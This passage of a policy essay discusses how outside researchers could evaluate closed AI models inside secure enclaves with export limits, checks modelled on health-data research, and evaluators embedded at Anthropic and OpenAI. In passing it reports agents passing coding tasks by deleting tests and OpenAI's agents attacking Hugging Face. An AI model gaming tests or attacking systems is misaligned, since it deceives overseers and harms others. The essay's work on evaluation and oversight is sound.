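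If developers won't give up control, Longpre and colleagues suggest that they at least commit to clear criteria, deadlines, reasons for each decision and an appeals process. Researchers would register their affiliation, goals, sensitive topics and timeline in advance. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would compare its activity with the registration before suspending it. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, and get a decision in perhaps 30 days. A per-purpose budget needs a protocol close to this registration form, with the volume of output as the main addition.

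The appeals process would have to change more, because it covers suspensions and not cases where a developer approves only a tenth of the tokens a team requested. A published formula would help, because if every team that registers a 3-point comparison gets 4,356 attempts, the developer has to explain why one team got 400. OpenAI already promises "clear, objective criteria" for its vetted security access, but only for deciding who gets access, not how much they may generate.

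There is no common standard for these budgets, though one would be better than a formula from each company. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current access as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with no shared operational definition of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides the subject into access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for the evaluation. A standard budget would have to cover all three, since 44 million tokens are of little use to a team that has only two days to use them.

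Interpretability researchers would depend most on whoever allocates the access, because they can't buy activations the way other researchers can buy ordinary tokens.

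## Keeping model outputs inside the enclave

Caps and budgets limit how much a model writes, but someone copying the model gains only from the text they can take away. In an enclave, the developer can let the model write as much as somebody is willing to pay for and limit exports instead. The university team could then repeat its coding evaluation until the results were precise enough. A reviewer would only have to judge whether a small file of scores could leave, not whether the team needed the extra precision.

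### One evaluation from start to finish

The evaluation consists of 4,356 attempts at 10,000 generated tokens each. With a limit on exports only, it would run as follows:

1. The team writes its program against a mock model, a stand-in that accepts the same requests and returns made-up responses.
2. The team and the developer read the program and approve it. Each also checks a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software, to be sure that the enclave will run what they approved.
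3. The developer loads the weights, the team loads its tasks, and the model makes its 4,356 attempts.
4. The enclave runs each task's tests on the agent's code and records a pass or a fail.
5. A reviewer checks that the results file contains only what the protocol promised, which here is one pass or fail per attempt and no free text.
6. The file leaves, and the transcripts stay inside in encrypted storage.

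The mock model, the joint approval and the fingerprint come from *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). The procedure in the paper also lets either side hide parts of its code from the other. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

### How much less information leaves

Each pass or fail carries at most one bit, so the results file carries at most 4,356 bits, or 545 bytes. At about 17 bits per token, the text behind it could carry 4,356 × 10,000 × 17 bits, roughly 740 million, which is 170,000 times as much. Exporting only the overall pass rate would take about 12 bits.

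Real text doesn't reach the maximum of seventeen bits per token, because most words are partly predictable from the ones before. If a good compression program needed three bits per token (an illustrative figure), the transcripts would come to about 130 million bits, still 30,000 times as many as the scores.

By the same measure, the 10 million tokens that taught a model competition mathematics would take up 3.75 megabytes of a copier's exports, at three bits per token. The honest evaluation has to export only 545 bytes. D ÷ R in the cap condition is therefore almost 6,900 when D and R both count exported bytes, compared with about 0.2 when they count generated tokens. A limit on exports can allow the evaluation and block the copying of such a narrow skill, which no limit on generated tokens could do.

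A dishonest team could hide text in permitted results, for instance in the last decimals of a long table, so the enclave also needs to limit the total size of each project's exports. With a limit of 100 kilobytes per project, exporting the mathematics set this way would take at least 38 projects, each filling its entire allowance with hidden text.

Some small exports are still useful for training. Suppose a copier brings 40,960 answers written by their own student model into the enclave, as many as UltraLM's reinforcement learning used, and has the closed model grade each one as good or bad. The grades would fit in 5 kilobytes. A size limit wouldn't catch this, but a reviewer reading the program in advance would see that it feeds outside answers to the closed model. The developer could therefore export results freely when a test grades the closed model, and set a separate, much lower limit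 when the closed model grades somebody else's work.

### What the pilots tested

OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic ran GPT-2 on only five rows of data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

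In the 2026 Gemini pilot, AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing the chipmaker NVIDIA. They too name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

They also describe two compromises. Google would have had to rewrite much of the software that runs Gemini to let AVERI inspect all of it. The project team judged this too much work, and AVERI accepted not being able to inspect everything. The pilot also relied on Google's own services to verify the enclave's fingerprint, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require.

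Neither pilot tested a limit on exports. In the 2026 run, AVERI decrypted the model's responses and its staff graded them, so the text evidently reached the evaluator. The enclave protected the weights and the prompts, but someone in AVERI's position who wanted to copy the model could have kept every response.

The technique also has to handle much larger jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) called for significant efficiency improvements before the technique could work for frontier models. The Gemini pilot ran on a single graphics processor, and its researchers name clusters of many machines as the next step. Long agent runs would be harder to support than sets of prompts, because the agent's tools must also be inside the enclave. An agent that needs the live web couldn't do its task in a sealed environment, though evaluators could give it saved copies of some sites.

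### How health researchers check outputs

Medical researchers have worked under export-only rules for years. They analyze patient records they can't take away in trusted research environments, which hold the data and release only checked results. Many of these environments follow the Five Safes framework. OpenSAFELY's *"Safe Outputs" and requesting release of files from the Level 4 Server* lists these as safe data, safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. A research program for closed models already has rough equivalents of the first four in its vetting and its enclave, but safe outputs would be new.

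OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on English health records. The Bennett Institute (2025) describes its procedure, which is close to the coding evaluation above. Researchers develop their code on randomly generated dummy data, and the platform runs the finished code on the real records. The results then go to a secure area called Airlock, where checkers can view them and ask for changes, and many results never leave that area.

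OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy* requires two trained checkers to review every output independently. They confirm that it doesn't reveal confidential information, and the researcher must ensure that it fits the project's purpose and isn't too large. A developer worried about distillation could adopt most of that wording unchanged.

The staffing looks manageable. The Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023) describes a core team of a dozen people and reports that all the checkers were researchers who used the platform themselves. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) counts 447 review requests between July 2021 and October 2022, or about 28 a month. With two checkers per request, each core member would have had about five reviews a month, and fewer if other trained researchers helped.

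Even so, the people who run these environments consider checking a problem. DARE UK's *SACRO*, a page about a project to automate part of the work, says that two expert staff typically check each output, which is expensive and can create a bottleneck for researchers. Simple scores might be easier to check in an AI enclave. A program can confirm in a fraction of a second that a file contains exactly 4,356 ones and zeros, so staff could focus on checking text and figures.

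Trained models are much harder to check than tables. OpenSAFELY's *Policies for researchers* lets checkers refuse a model that predicts patients' risks if its file is too large for them to assess. OpenSAFELY also excludes some machine-learning methods, partly because of the computing they require and because nobody has worked out how to check their outputs safely. DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)* describes a later phase of the project, with tools for estimating how much private data a trained model might reveal.

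Those tools wouldn't show whether an export could be used for distillation. A health-data checker looks for results that could identify a person, whereas a checker at an AI enclave would look for text that could train a student model. There is no agreed way to measure that, so the enclave's checker would have to rely mostly on the export's size and whether it fits the declared protocol.

### What each kind of research has to take out

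The table estimates output sizes, using the university team's four-part project as an example. It assumes four bytes per token of text, 50 red-team transcripts, 200 feature descriptions of 20 tokens each, and ten measurements per preference response.

| Activity | Generated inside | What leaves | Size of the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 44 million tokens | A pass or fail for each attempt | 545 bytes |
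| Red-teaming | 10 million tokens | 50 selected transcripts | 100 kilobytes |
| Interpretability | Almost none | Feature descriptions and plots | 16 kilobytes, plus the plots |
| Preference data | 50 million tokens | Measurements of 100,000 responses, without the text | 2 megabytes |

Evaluation fits best, because a score is the product and a program can usually compute it.

Red-teamers need to export more than a success rate, because a developer can't fix a weakness from a rate alone and readers of a paper would want to see some of the attacks. But a team doesn't have to export every attack that worked. If 3% of its 20,000 attempts succeeded, as in the Gray Swan contests, it would have 600 successes and could choose 50 that show different weaknesses. At 500 tokens each, those contain 25,000 tokens of model output, which is very little for someone trying to copy the model. The reviewer would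 have to check the content of these responses more closely, since even one may contain instructions that shouldn't leave the enclave at all.

Red-teamers also have to read each response before they write the next prompt, so the enclave must show them text on a screen. At 250 words a minute, reading 10 million tokens would take about 500 hours. Somebody who photographed the screen while scrolling could capture the text much faster, so the enclave would need to limit how much it displays, or the developer would have to supervise the room.

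Among interpretability outputs, dictionaries are the difficult ones to release. At 2.1 gigabytes per layer, a dictionary is too large for a checker to read, which would be a reason to refuse its release under OpenSAFELY's rule for models. If the developer kept the dictionary in the enclave and let other teams use it there, researchers would lose fairly little, because a dictionary is of little use without the model's activations.

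A preference dataset in an enclave is useful only if the text can leave or the training happens inside. If a team trains a reward model inside, it will want to take the model out. With seven billion weights at two bytes each, that file would be 14 gigabytes, 70 times the size of the text it was trained on. A dishonest team could train a copy of the closed model inside the enclave and call it a reward model. The developer could let the team train and test models inside but keep the weights there. That would suit a study of training methods but would be useless to anyone who wanted to build a product.

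Some preference research doesn't need the text itself, only measurements like those Zilinskas and colleagues used, such as each answer's length. A program in the enclave could take these, but the resulting table would still be large enough to hide about 5 million tokens at three bits each, half the size of the mathematics set. It would be safer to run the statistical analysis inside as well and export only the estimates. But the people who vote have to see the answers, and an arena open to the public can't put hundreds of thousands of visitors in an enclave. For collecting votes from the public, a budget for exported text is probably the only workable limit.

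### Errors that a score can't show

The main scientific drawback of exporting only scores is that scores can be wrong. An agent may pass a coding task by deleting the test, or fail because the test is broken. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, advises evaluators to search actively for cheating, which they can't do with only pass/fail scores.

Researchers can check for cheating inside the enclave, without exporting the transcripts. If cheating accounts for 2% of the passes, a researcher who reads 150 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). At 10,000 tokens each, reading those 150 would take about 75 hours. Reading all 4,356 attempts would take almost 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, so even a team that could export everything would have to sample or use software.

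Software also makes mistakes. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report, in which they acknowledged that the amount of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was overconfident. UK AISI has released an open-source tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. An enclave could include a similar tool, which researchers would need more there than elsewhere because they couldn't take the records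 out to use their own software.

Outside graders, such as those in AA-Briefcase, are another difficulty, because text leaves the enclave when the team sends a document to another company's API for grading. An open model could grade inside the enclave, perhaps less well, or the other company could load its own model there under the same protections. Human experts would need accounts in the enclave and time to get used to it.

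Encryption should add little to the cost if NVIDIA's figure holds for larger systems, but reserving the machines may add more. An API provider spreads its hardware costs over many customers, whereas a research team would occupy part of an enclave even while its agents wait for tools and its members read transcripts. At $25 per million output tokens, the evaluation's text would cost about $1,100 through an ordinary API, and probably more in a dedicated enclave. A team with "unlimited" generation would therefore still be limited by its budget, though not by suspicion of distillation.

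### Transcript quotas and later inspection

A transcript quota would let researchers publish some evidence. Suppose each project could export 100 reviewed transcripts of 10,000 tokens each. Ten colluding projects could then export as much text as the mathematics set contains. If researchers could read the hidden reasoning inside the enclave but export only the visible fifth of each transcript, exporting that much text would take 50 projects, and the text would lack the reasoning that made the mathematics set effective. How well the enclave prevents copying therefore depends much more on the quota than on the scores.

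The researchers could choose half of the transcripts to illustrate their findings and have the enclave draw the other half at random, so that readers also see ordinary attempts. This would make the published sample more representative, but the random half wouldn't be noticeably less useful to a copier, since OpenThoughts found that filtering out bad answers hardly mattered.

Replication is harder to arrange. Other researchers would normally rerun the analysis on published transcripts, but here they would have to come to the enclave. The records are easy to store, since 44 million tokens take up about 175 megabytes. The developer would also have to keep the old model available, because without it researchers could only check the analysis, not repeat the attempts. If the developer decides who may enter, it can keep out the critics most likely to find an error. The outside allocators that Longpre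 and colleagues proposed for access to models could also decide who inspects old results.

A developer could also release the full transcripts after a delay of, say, one year. By then, the transcripts would be less useful to a copier who wanted the newest skills, and open models may already have any skills that could be learned from them.

Delay is also a problem for the researchers, who want to publish while people still use the model. OpenSAFELY's *Publication of results policy* separates the two decisions that cause delay, release and publication. Once checkers have released a result, the team can share it in confidence with collaborators, and a further review comes before publication. An AI enclave could likewise release the scores at once and let the team write its paper while reviewers read the transcripts. If the scores suggested an urgent danger, the team could warn the developer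 and a government institute without waiting for either review.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI pledged to do the same. Like an enclave, this arrangement lets outsiders study a model without taking its outputs with them, but it relies on company hardware and contracts instead of encryption.

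Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier get less access and need approval to publish.

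OpenAI's first agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI provides the devices and may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research, another evaluator, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can't ask Apollo for redactions just because a finding is unfavorable.

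Embedded evaluators can learn things that they could not learn by running programs in a sealed enclave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and discussions with its engineers, depending on the assessment. An evaluator who finds something strange in a transcript can ask how the company trained the model, whereas a team in an enclave would have to write another program and wait for approval. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

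These programs are also very small. Six people from one organization can study a few questions in depth, but a company can't give desks and laptops to the 100,000 academics for whom OpenAI announced free accounts. An enclave could serve many more teams, since most would need only an account and a review of what they take out.

The companies worry less about embedded evaluators copying text than about what they might remember. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says the laboratories fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring them from working at two laboratories at once. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how it tries to reduce this risk with six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. A training method that fits in one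 sentence could be worth more to a competitor than thousands of transcripts, and an export limit cannot stop an evaluator from remembering it. A team in an enclave that sees only the model's behavior learns fewer such secrets.

Both arrangements let the company influence what the public learns. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a laboratory considers a trade secret can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to disputes over redactions. The evaluators' business ties can matter too. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

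An enclave can largely avoid this problem for scores. If both sides approve the format of the results before the run, a program can release the pass rate whether it is embarrassing or flattering. Transcripts still need a human reviewer, who could reject the most damaging ones and cite distillation as the reason. The enclave's rules could require the reviewer to give a reason for every refusal and let the researchers dispute it in public, as METR can at Anthropic. The reviewers could also come from outside the company and ideally be researchers who use the enclave, as they are at OpenSAFELY.
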